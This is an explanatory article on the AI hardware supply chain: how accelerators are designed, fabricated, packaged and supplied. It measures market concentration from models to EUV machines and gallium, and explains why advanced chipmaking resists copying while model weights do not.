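# AI chip manufacturing, copyable models and the balance of market power in AI

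## What are AI chips and AI models, and what would it mean to control them?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed for the kind of arithmetic that artificial intelligence needs in bulk. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google has its own, called the tensor processing unit (TPU). An AI model is software made up of a very large set of numbers and a recipe for combining them. It can turn a question into an answer or a description into a picture. Only a handful of firms can manufacture the best chips, but anyone who gets hold of a model's numbers can copy them. This difference is the basis of a common argument about who will earn the money in AI and which countries will have leverage over others.

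### From a question back to a factory

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text travels to a data centre, a building full of computers with its own large supply of power and cooling. Software there splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Engineers call this running the model, or inference.

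A model is a network of simple processing units. Its weights are numbers that give the strength of the connections between those units, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to its published description, *Kimi K3*. Each weight in use needs about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes roughly 208 billion operations and a 500-token answer about 100 trillion. An accelerator can handle this because it does thousands of multiplications at once, and because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked right next to the processor supplies the weights fast enough to keep it busy. This kind of processing capacity is usually called compute.

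Accelerators are made in chip factories, called fabs. Nvidia has no fabs, so it designs the circuits and pays a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, to make them. Its main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) traces the supply chain further back. An accelerator needs a processor, memory and the packaging that joins them, and making these requires design software and the lithography machines that print the circuits. All of this requires electricity, which depends on mined and refined minerals.

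The weights, by contrast, come from training. They start out as meaningless values. The model predicts the next token in a passage of real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction better. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, repeated this over 33 trillion tokens for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has 1.6 trillion weights. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, post-training, adapts the model to particular uses such as conversation or programming.

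A developer pays once to train a model and again each time someone asks it a question. A training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but models answer so many questions that running them uses most of the compute in AI, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The estimates it cites, 90 percent of the workload at Amazon's cloud business and 60 percent at Google, date from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were widely used. Newer "reasoning" models need still more compute for each question because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. So a shortage of chips hurts people who only want to use a model as well as people who want to build one.

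### A file and a machine

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online ten days later. Models whose weights anyone may download and run are called open-weight, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists K3 as the largest released up to that time. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, and takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Moonshot keeps its own copy, and the thousandth copy costs no more to make than the second.

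The model's weights are free to download, but to answer questions at a useful speed they have to be held in the fast memory of accelerators. Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 accelerators, according to iGeeksBlog. Anyone without such a system has to rent one or pay a company that has one to run the model for them.

Unlike models, chips are what economists call rival goods, meaning that while one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Each additional chip also requires its own silicon, memory and time in a fab. Sastry and colleagues add that it is easy to keep people from using a chip, whereas published data, algorithms and models can be shared at almost no cost.

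People sometimes put the point by saying that a chip serves one user at a time. That is not literally true, and the correction matters for anyone who wants to work out costs. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and uses all its weights on short texts. To produce the next token for a batch of *b* users, the chip has to read all the weights from memory once and then do the arithmetic for every user. It can do both at the same time, so the slower job sets the pace:

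time per token = the larger of *pN*/*B* and 2*Nb*/*C*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* the bytes per weight, *B* the bytes the chip can read per second and *C* the operations it can do per second. While the batch is small, reading the weights takes longer than computing, so another user adds nothing to the wait. The two times are equal when the number of users *b* = *pC*/2*B*. With round numbers of two bytes per weight, 10¹⁵ operations per second and 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, *b* is about 333. Beyond that number everybody waits longer and the cost per token stops falling, so Erdil concludes that the operator does better to send the extra requests to another chip. A few hundred people can therefore share a chip's capacity, but that capacity is still rival, unlike a file, because a popular service fills its chips and then has to buy more.

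Most leading American developers do not publish their models' weights. They keep them on guarded servers and sell answers through a website or a programming interface. As long as the weights stay secret, a developer can shut people out of a model just as an owner can shut them out of a chip. But stolen weights, unlike a stolen chip, can be copied and given to everyone. A rival can also train its own model on the answers, without access to the weights.

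### Who controls a chip, and what for

Control over chips can lie in four places, usually in different hands. Take an Nvidia accelerator in a data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia designed it, and so decided what it can do, which software suits it and, within limits, what it costs and which customers get theirs first. TSMC manufactured it. A foundry can give one designer more production than another, or turn a designer away, but it makes chips to order and does not choose who finally uses them. The cloud company that bought the accelerator owns it, which gives the company a blunt kind of control. Sastry and colleagues note that whoever has the chip can cut off a user by disconnecting the chip from the network or the power. Most AI developers rent their compute, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China.

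The fourth place is a government office. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell or supply something abroad. Through such rules, the United States can decide whether Nvidia may export the accelerator, even though the government did not design, make or buy the chip. In October 2022 it banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and tightly restricted the equipment and software that China would need to make its own.

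Ownership differs from the other three forms of control because it applies after delivery. A designer, a foundry or a licensing office can withhold a chip only before it is delivered. After that, the owner can use it for years, unless someone has built in a way to disable it remotely, which Sastry and colleagues discussed as a proposal in 2024. Refusing to supply chips therefore affects a country slowly if it already has plenty, and quickly if it has few or needs each new generation.

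The effects of control also depend on how the holder uses it. A company may use it to charge more. Economists define market power as the ability to keep prices above cost without losing customers to rivals. A company or state may instead refuse to supply others, and can use the threat of refusal as leverage to win concessions on unrelated matters. Or the holder may keep the chips or models for its own use, which gives it a capability that others lack. For example, a government with the only model good enough to find certain flaws in its rivals' software benefits from that model without selling it or threatening anyone.

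The seller of an input that makes up very little of a product's cost can do little harm by raising its price, but can do a lot by refusing to sell. Akimitsu uses the standard result that if an input's price rises by some small percentage, the cost of the finished product rises by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. Gallium, a metal that China refines almost alone, is a negligible part of what a chip costs. If its share were a tenth of one percent, doubling its price would add about a tenth of one percent to the cost of the chip. But a manufacturer that needs gallium cannot make the chip without it. Compute, by contrast, is a large part of what a leading AI developer spends. If it were half, a 20 percent rise in the price of compute would add 10 percent to the developer's costs, so a seller of accelerators can hurt its customers either by raising the price or by refusing to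 sell.

Suppliers of AI services, like chipmakers, can refuse customers. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that countries that import their AI services are exposed to high prices, interruptions, export controls and selective access, where a supplier lets only some customers use its best models.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of how few sellers a market has is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, one takes each firm's share of the market in percent, squares it and adds up the results:

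HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If two firms each have half the market, the index is 50² + 50² = 5,000. If one has 90 percent and the other 10, it rises to 90² + 10² = 8,200, because squaring gives the larger firm extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 2 in the even case and about 1.2 in the lopsided one.

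American officials use the index to judge mergers. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which scores 2,600. A merger of the two smaller firms would add 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points. Under the department's *Guideline 1*, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger that adds more than 100 points in such a market is presumed illegal unless the firms can show otherwise. A market of five equal firms is highly concentrated by this measure, with a score of 2,000, but a market of six scores only 1,667.

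Officials chose the 1,800 threshold in 1982, but no economic principle requires that exact figure. The 2010 guidelines raised it to 2,500, and the 2023 guidelines returned it to 1,800. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes this reduction as part of a heightened attention to market structure. The Trump administration has kept the 2023 guidelines, according to Covington's *Considering judicial treatment of the 2023 merger guidelines* (2025). The threshold applies only to mergers, so a company that reaches a 90 percent market share by outselling its competitors has not broken this rule.

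A high index is a reason to suspect market power, but it doesn't prove it. When there are few sellers, buyers who dislike a price have few alternatives, and the sellers can easily monitor one another's prices. Akimitsu, who applies the index to the whole AI supply chain, reviews economists' objections to this inference. Carl Shapiro argues that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, in which case buyers may be getting a good deal. Another objection is that measured concentration depends on how the market is defined. One study found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

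AI models are far more concentrated when counted by country than by developer. In Akimitsu's sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 48 percent of frontier models, the most capable of their time, and American ones released 41 percent. Those two shares alone give a concentration index of 48² + 41² = 3,985, while the index by developer was around 490. Customers can therefore choose among many companies, but a government that wants a supplier outside China and the United States has very little choice.

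Akimitsu replies that the steps in making a chip do not suffer from the boundary problem, because a buyer cannot substitute anything for them. This is a fair point, and it makes a high score for such a step good evidence of a bottleneck, where losing a supplier would stop production. But the score is weaker evidence that the supplier can charge high prices. A sole supplier with three or four very large customers may have to keep its prices modest, since any of them could pay to develop a rival. The OECD puts more weight on whether newcomers can enter a market and customers can switch suppliers. The index measures neither.

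### The argument

The strategic argument about chips and models is that profit and leverage must move from those who train models to those who make chips, for two reasons. First, rivals can copy or imitate a model, and some developers give theirs away, so competition will push the price of a model down towards the cost of running it. Second, nobody can copy an advanced chip that way, few firms can manufacture one, and every leading model needs large numbers of them for training and running.

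Here, "those who make chips" includes a designer in California, a foundry in Taiwan and a maker of lithography machines in the Netherlands, and it is unclear from the argument how they would divide the gains. Profit and leverage are also lumped together, although a government that blocks a sale gains leverage while its own chip company loses revenue.

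## Who makes advanced AI chips, and where?

Making an AI accelerator involves several industries, from design software to refined metals. Some steps have a single supplier, and others have three to five.

### Design

A modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that do its arithmetic, which is too many to lay out by hand. Engineers describe what a circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software places the transistors and wires and tests the design before the chip is made. The main sellers of this software are the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, which belongs to a German group. Together they hold 74 percent of the market, according to Akimitsu. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, mostly from American and British firms. Companies based in the United States took 68 percent of the combined revenue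 from software and licences in 2022, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the American chip industry's trade association.

Nvidia, a California company, designs about 86 percent of AI accelerators, according to the analysts' estimate that Akimitsu uses. AMD, Google and China's Huawei design much of the rest, and Broadcom helps other companies develop their own chips. Many of Google's chips go straight into its own data centres and never have a market price, so the estimate depends on how analysts value them.

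### Lithography

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a light-sensitive coating on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Other machines then add or remove material where the pattern allows, and the fab repeats this layer by layer. Finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength, and the finest need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with EUV. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a fab needs EUV to make chips of the 5-nanometre generation and finer, which include AI accelerators for data centres.

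ASML also leads in older kinds of lithography. Varadarajan and colleagues put one European company's share of the whole lithography market at 87 percent. Other equipment has more suppliers. Two American firms and a Japanese one hold 70 to 80 percent of the market for machines that deposit material on the wafer, and the market for machines that remove material is similar. Five firms sell 90 percent of the blank wafers, according to Akimitsu.

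### Fabrication

The OECD was able to classify 810 of the world's working fabs by what they make. Only 48 of them can produce logic chips (processors rather than memory) finer than 20 nanometres, and nearly all of those make nothing else.

TSMC dominates the foundry business. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in almost $40.2 billion, or 72.5 percent of the market, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9 percent, and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had 5.4 percent. Taiwan's UMC and the American company GlobalFoundries followed with 3.9 and 3.2 percent. TSMC's share contributes 72.5² = 5,256 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The other nine foundries in the top ten together add fewer than 100, for a total of about 5,350.

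TrendForce's figure is TSMC's share of all foundry revenue, not just revenue from AI chips. The total includes the display drivers and power-management chips that smaller foundries make, and TSMC's revenue includes processors for iPhones. TSMC's share of AI chips could therefore be much higher than its overall share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foundries earn $30 of every $100 from AI chips and that TSMC receives 95 percent of that, or $28.50. If TSMC also receives 63 percent of the other $70, or about $44, its overall share is roughly 72.5 percent.

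TSMC's share of AI chips is probably well above 72.5 percent, because Nvidia has most of the accelerator market and relies mainly on TSMC. TrendForce also found that demand for AI processors was keeping TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre lines fully booked. The main exception to this reliance on TSMC is China, where SMIC makes accelerators for Huawei.

TSMC's share is smaller if the market is defined more broadly. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects TSMC to have 44 percent in 2026 of a market that also includes manufacturers, such as Intel, that make chips they design themselves. That share alone would add 44² = 1,936 points to the concentration index, still above the American threshold of 1,800.

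Samsung and Intel both beat TSMC to market with a 2-nanometre chip. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) dates Samsung's Exynos 2600, a phone processor, and Intel's Panther Lake, a laptop processor, to the first quarter of 2026, and forecasts the first device with a TSMC 2-nanometre chip for the third quarter. The 2-nanometre label is less informative than it seems, because generation names stopped matching any simple measurement some years ago and, as the OECD notes, now depend partly on marketing. Samsung was also still struggling with its yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global semiconductor foundry market share*.

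So far the launches have not weakened TSMC's position. Samsung's foundry share was 7.1 percent in the last quarter of 2025, when it shipped its first 2-nanometre products (Evertiq, *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share*, 2026). The share then fell over the next two quarters to 5.9 percent. TSMC booked its first 2-nanometre revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and had record earnings in the third. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who heard the company asserting its bargaining power more openly than before. Still, a designer unhappy with TSMC's prices can now approach two other companies for the newest generation, Samsung and Intel, and Intel manufactures in the United States. But making a phone or laptop chip does not prove that either company can make large AI accelerators in volume.

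Taiwan's share of this production is harder to establish than TSMC's market share. Akimitsu puts 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication there, but the figure comes from a 2021 report. BCG's *Strengthening the global semiconductor supply chain* gave the same number for chips finer than 10 nanometres, with South Korea making the other 8 percent. Varadarajan and colleagues, using the same 10-nanometre limit, later put the 2022 split at 69 percent for Taiwan and 31 percent for South Korea. Such a large change in so short a time is probably due partly to how the consultants classified Korean fabs. TrendForce's figure of 71 percent for advanced capacity in 2021, cited in I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*, is another reason to doubt the 92 percent figure.

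The answer also depends on what counts as advanced. Van Gerven reports in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* that, around the end of 2023, Taiwan had 68 percent of capacity at 16/14 nanometres and finer, but 80 percent of the capacity that uses EUV. The OECD's count for September 2025 covers all logic finer than 20 nanometres. It gives Taiwan 1.55 million wafers a month, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. Taiwan has 56 percent of the combined total for those three, and its share would be lower if South Korea and everyone else were included.

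The EUV figure is the most relevant of these for AI accelerators, because they need EUV and much of the capacity in the OECD's broader count lacks it. Four fifths is a better estimate than 92 percent, although it is three years old and new fabs in Arizona will have reduced it somewhat.

### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, sell practically all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 percent and Micron at 18 percent (the total is 101 because of rounding). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung had 15 percent.

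Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM sales. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. The estimate is rough because Bernstein based it on export statistics for the Korean provinces where the two firms have their plants. Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest supplier in 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Together, the two Korean firms have more than four fifths of the HBM market. China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, had 9 percent of the overall DRAM market in the third quarter but does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM figures.

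The processor and memory then have to be joined into one unit. In TSMC's process, called CoWoS, a thin layer of silicon sits under the processor and the memory stacks and connects them with much finer wiring than a circuit board could carry. According to Akimitsu, TSMC does 90 percent of this work, so a customer that found another foundry for its processor might still need TSMC to package it. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month.

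The 90 percent figure in Akimitsu's table covers only part of what the label "advanced packaging" describes. Varadarajan and colleagues put advanced packaging of all kinds at just under half of a $95 billion market for assembling, testing and packaging chips. Many companies besides TSMC do advanced packaging. Conventional packaging is cheaper and more labour-intensive. Mainland China has about 30 percent of the world's capacity for assembly, testing and packaging, and Taiwan has about 28 percent.

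### Refined minerals

China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. The metal is a by-product. Bauxite contains traces of it, which refiners can extract while turning the bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium, according to Akimitsu. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan produced gallium until cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Akimitsu also cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces.

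Gallium is used mainly in specialised semiconductors that carry data over optical links or convert electrical power, and hardly at all in the processor's silicon. A shortage would therefore affect the equipment around AI accelerators first. China has already restricted gallium exports, and it also makes 87 percent of the world's silicon metal, the starting material for wafers.

China's share of processing also exceeds its share of reserves for other minerals. It holds 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the graphite, and it holds 1.3 percent of cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the cobalt. These two minerals matter mostly for batteries and power equipment. Akimitsu concludes that companies and governments created this concentration and could build refineries elsewhere, although it would take years and new refiners would have to survive a price war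 with existing ones.

### One scale for the whole chain

Akimitsu's August 2026 study calculates the concentration index for most of these steps from published market shares. It leaves small suppliers that a source groups as "others" out of the sum of squares, so each result is a minimum. It also grades the quality of the evidence behind each number. For instance, the gallium shares come from official statistics, while the cloud figure uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity.

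The HBM figure is easy to check. Akimitsu prints only the leading share, 57 percent, and an index of 4,174. If the other two suppliers had 22 and 21 percent, then

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Lapedus, in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, reports the same shares from Counterpoint for the third quarter of 2025. Akimitsu dates the table to July 2026, so this row was about nine months out of date. The shares for the second quarter of 2026 give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913. Without a fourth supplier, the index cannot fall below 3,333, its value for three equal firms.

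The study's main finding is that concentration rises from about 1,150 for the use of AI models to 8,100 for packaging and 10,000, the maximum, for EUV machines. Akimitsu argues that competition authorities have therefore focused on the wrong markets, since they mostly study models and cloud services.

Part of that rise comes from a change of unit, because the rows for models and chips count firms and the rows for minerals count countries. This can be fixed by counting every step by country, adding together the shares of suppliers based in the same country before squaring the total. In the table below, the figures by firm are Akimitsu's, except those for foundries and accelerators, and so is the country figure for gallium. The other figures by country are calculated from the shares, and "at least" marks those that use only the leading suppliers.

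| Step | Leading suppliers | Share | Index by firm | Index by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | About a dozen developers, mostly Chinese and American | 19% (largest) | 1,150 | 5,445 |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63% (together) | 1,410 | at least 3,969 |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (Germany) | 74% (together) | 2,030 | – |
| HBM, third quarter of 2025 | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 57% (largest) | 4,174 | 6,682 |
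| Foundries, all chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% | 5,350 | 6,200 |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (US) | 86% | at least 7,396 | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Gallium | Chinese producers | 99% | – | 9,804 |

EUV machines have a market concentration score almost nine times as high as that of models when measured by firm, but less than twice as high when measured by country. The country score for models is close to those for memory and foundries. A government worried about being cut off can choose between two countries for models, but often has only one option for the physical steps.

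Another weakness of the model figure is that it comes from a single marketplace, OpenRouter, which lets programmers send requests to many different models through one account. Its customers have already chosen to shop around, and its data leave out anyone who uses a developer's own chatbot or buys from the developer directly. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of its activity in July 2026, but there is little reason to think that businesses and the public at large choose in the same way. Measuring usage also gives a cheap answer as much weight as an expensive one. Akimitsu acknowledges that the figure is a proxy. The index of about 490 by developer is no better a guide, because it counts releases and so gives a model nobody uses the same weight as one with a hundred million users.

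Revenue would be a better measure of market power, and it would probably show more concentration. If three developers each earned a quarter of the industry's revenue, they alone would contribute 3 × 25² = 1,875 points, which would be enough for the market for models to count as highly concentrated too.

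## Why is advanced chip manufacturing so hard to copy?

A large market share gives a company lasting power only if others find it hard to enter the market. Many have tried to enter advanced chipmaking, including well-funded companies, governments with even larger budgets, and engineers who had already made such chips elsewhere. Few have succeeded, because each obstacle makes the others harder to overcome.

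### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs it, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the machine produces the light in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026). It releases droplets of tin and hits each one with a laser three times. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light. The lasers fire 50,000 times a second, according to Potkin's Reuters investigation, *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* (2025).

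In each machine, about 18 mirrors collect the light and carry it to the wafer via a mask, a stencil that holds the pattern for one layer of the chip. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in one of them spoils the image. The German company Carl Zeiss takes months to make a mirror. ASML can now build roughly 70 machines a year, which requires about 1,260 mirrors. Dylan Patel calls the mirror-making "artisanal" and guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it, all of them highly specialised.

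The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions during exposure and accelerate at about nine times gravity. A 3-nanometre chip has around 70 patterned layers, 20 of which need EUV. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019.

These difficulties explain why ASML has no competitor. They do not explain TSMC's lead, since Samsung and Intel can buy the same machines.

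### Yield and know-how

TSMC's advantage over Samsung and Intel lies largely in its yield of working chips. A simple model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random. If *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip in square centimetres, the yield is

*Y* = e⁻ᴬᴰ

At one defect per ten square centimetres, a phone processor of 1.4 square centimetres has a yield, or share of working chips, of 87 percent. The largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 8.6 square centimetres, and its yield is only 42 percent. Halving the defects raises these yields to 93 and 65 percent. Big AI accelerators are close to the maximum size, so a fab with good yields on phone chips can still have poor yields on accelerators. Designers reduce the losses by adding spare circuits and switching off the broken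 ones.

Engineers find and remove defects by processing many wafers. In an older interview, *How the semiconductor industry actually works*, Dylan Patel and Jon Y, who runs the YouTube channel Asianometry, describe the work as a very long series of experiments. Every tool has settings for pressure, temperature and chemicals, and changing one may improve the yield but make the chip slower. A foundry with many customers can run more of these experiments, and the customers' orders pay for them. A newcomer has to learn the same lessons with few orders and a poor product. If two fabs have the same cost per wafer, the one with a 50 percent yield spends 1.8 times as much on each working chip as the one with a 90 percent yield.

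Much of what engineers learn this way is hard to write down. Some spend their whole career on one step, such as how hydrogen fluoride etches a particular material. Jon Y compares their training to an apprenticeship, and says the apprentices stopped coming in America and moved to Taiwan.

Theft has therefore achieved less than one might expect. Dylan Patel said in the same interview that China had been hacking ASML for more than five years and, in his view, already had the company's files, but that an EUV machine is "just a very difficult thing to build". In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. Potkin reports that the engineer filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support.

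Hiring people has worked much better. Liang Mong Song, one of TSMC's top researchers, moved to Samsung after losing a contest to lead research and development, and took a group of TSMC engineers with him. According to Jon Y, Liang persuaded Samsung to drop its gradual approach and go straight for the leading edge, and Samsung won back a large part of Apple's business. TSMC responded by running its research day and night, and regained the lead. It also sued Liang over trade secrets. He then went to SMIC, which caught up quickly too.

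But Samsung and SMIC already had fabs, equipment and customers when Liang arrived, so they mainly lacked knowledge. A Chinese EUV project in Shenzhen has lacked other things as well. Potkin reports that former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built a prototype there by early 2025. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components. At the end of 2025 the prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, mainly because the team could not get mirrors as good as Zeiss's. Potkin's sources thought it would have been nearly impossible to get this far without the ASML veterans.

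### Designs that fit one foundry

A chip designer who switches foundries must lay out the chip again, repeat the tests and pay for a new set of masks, because the design files are specific to one foundry. Each foundry supplies its own library of standard cells, which are small ready-made groups of transistors whose sizes and rules differ between foundries. It also supplies a process design kit, which the design software uses to predict how circuits will behave on that foundry's process.

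Chip designers tend to stay with the foundry that has the best tools, and those tools improve as more designers use them. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC and found only one type of standard cell. A comparable TSMC process offers a compact type and a faster type. Ahmad and Wagner suspect SMIC offers less choice because it has fewer customers and because Chinese design software is less developed. Nvidia, the customer a rival foundry would most like to have, buys all its top GPUs from TSMC, according to Haver Analytics' *From Foundries to Fortunes* (2026).

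### What a gigawatt of chips requires

AI companies often measure computing capacity by the electricity it draws. Dylan Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. The number of EUV machines follows from this:

3-nanometre exposures: 55,000 wafers × 20 EUV layers = 1.1 million

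All exposures, including the 5-nanometre chips and memory: about 2 million

One machine's yearly capacity: 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90 percent running time ≈ 590,000

Machines needed: 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

He rounds this to three and a half machines, which cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre they supply costs about $50 billion. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines, and Dylan Patel expects ASML's yearly output to rise from 70 to a little over 100 by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, enough for 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if nobody used the machines for phones or computers. He expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026. So the supply of EUV machines does limit AI, but the limit is still some way off.

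In a second interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel turned to the cost of the fabs themselves. He had a language model work through SemiAnalysis's equipment data, and it put the tools needed to make a gigawatt of chips every year at $3 billion to $4 billion. With clean rooms and buildings, the total is roughly $6 billion. He assumed that a gigawatt of chips brings in $100 billion a year for the companies that sell AI. Over five years, the chips from the first year earn money five times, those from the second year four times, and so on:

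(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × $100 billion = $1.5 trillion

Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that $6 billion leads to $1.5 trillion is too high. If it were right, it would be odd that investors are not rushing to build fabs. Dylan Patel says in the same conversation that Anthropic has earned up to $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt. This halves the total to $750 billion, and most AI companies earn much less from their chips than Anthropic does.

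More importantly, the fab's owner does not receive this revenue. Suppose a foundry charges $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer. The 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt then bring in $1.1 billion a year, about 2 percent of what Anthropic could earn with the finished chips. The rest pays for memory, data centres, power and research, and provides the other companies' profits. Building a fab can still be a good investment at that price, but a much less profitable one than the $1.5 trillion suggests.

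### Why suppliers expand slowly

Chipmakers are also cautious about expanding because they have built too much before. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. When AI pushed memory prices up, they took another three to six months to resume, and a fab takes about two years to build. Dylan Patel therefore expects little new memory capacity before late 2027 or 2028. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects memory supply to catch up with demand in mid to late 2028, according to RYT9's *SMIC มองอุตสาหกรรม AI ยังอยู่ช่วงเริ่มต้น* (2026).

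Demand forecasts also shrink further down the supply chain. An AI company wants a certain number of chips, Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer, and some of Nvidia's suppliers plan for half. At the time of the first interview, Zeiss did not think it would need to make mirrors for 100 machines a year. By the second interview, a few months later, it had accepted that figure, which Dylan Patel considers too low.

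High prices would normally encourage suppliers to make more EUV machines, but ASML has never raised its prices by more than its machines improved. Dylan Patel thinks someone who could get an EUV machine for $400 million might later resell it for over a billion. Because ASML does not charge that much, neither it nor Zeiss sees the full value of another machine. Patel believes paying Zeiss $10 billion to expand, and making similar offers to the other suppliers, would raise output. He does not expect anyone to do this for at least three years, because AI companies are already short of capital for data centres.

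Existing manufacturers' expansion plans also deter new entrants. TSMC intends to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told CNBC that the company did not plan "to leave any food on the table for anybody else" (*TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand*, 2026). A foundry that began construction today would open in two or three years and then need more time to improve its yield. By then TSMC's new fabs would be running, and demand might have fallen.

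Elon Musk wants to build a "TeraFab" that would process a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. Dylan Patel thinks Musk could build the clean rooms in a year or two, but doubts that he could develop a manufacturing process quickly.

### Moving production to other countries

TSMC has shown that it can make advanced chips outside Taiwan. It announced its first Arizona fab in 2020. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the fab was increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that TSMC's Arizona operation is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year.

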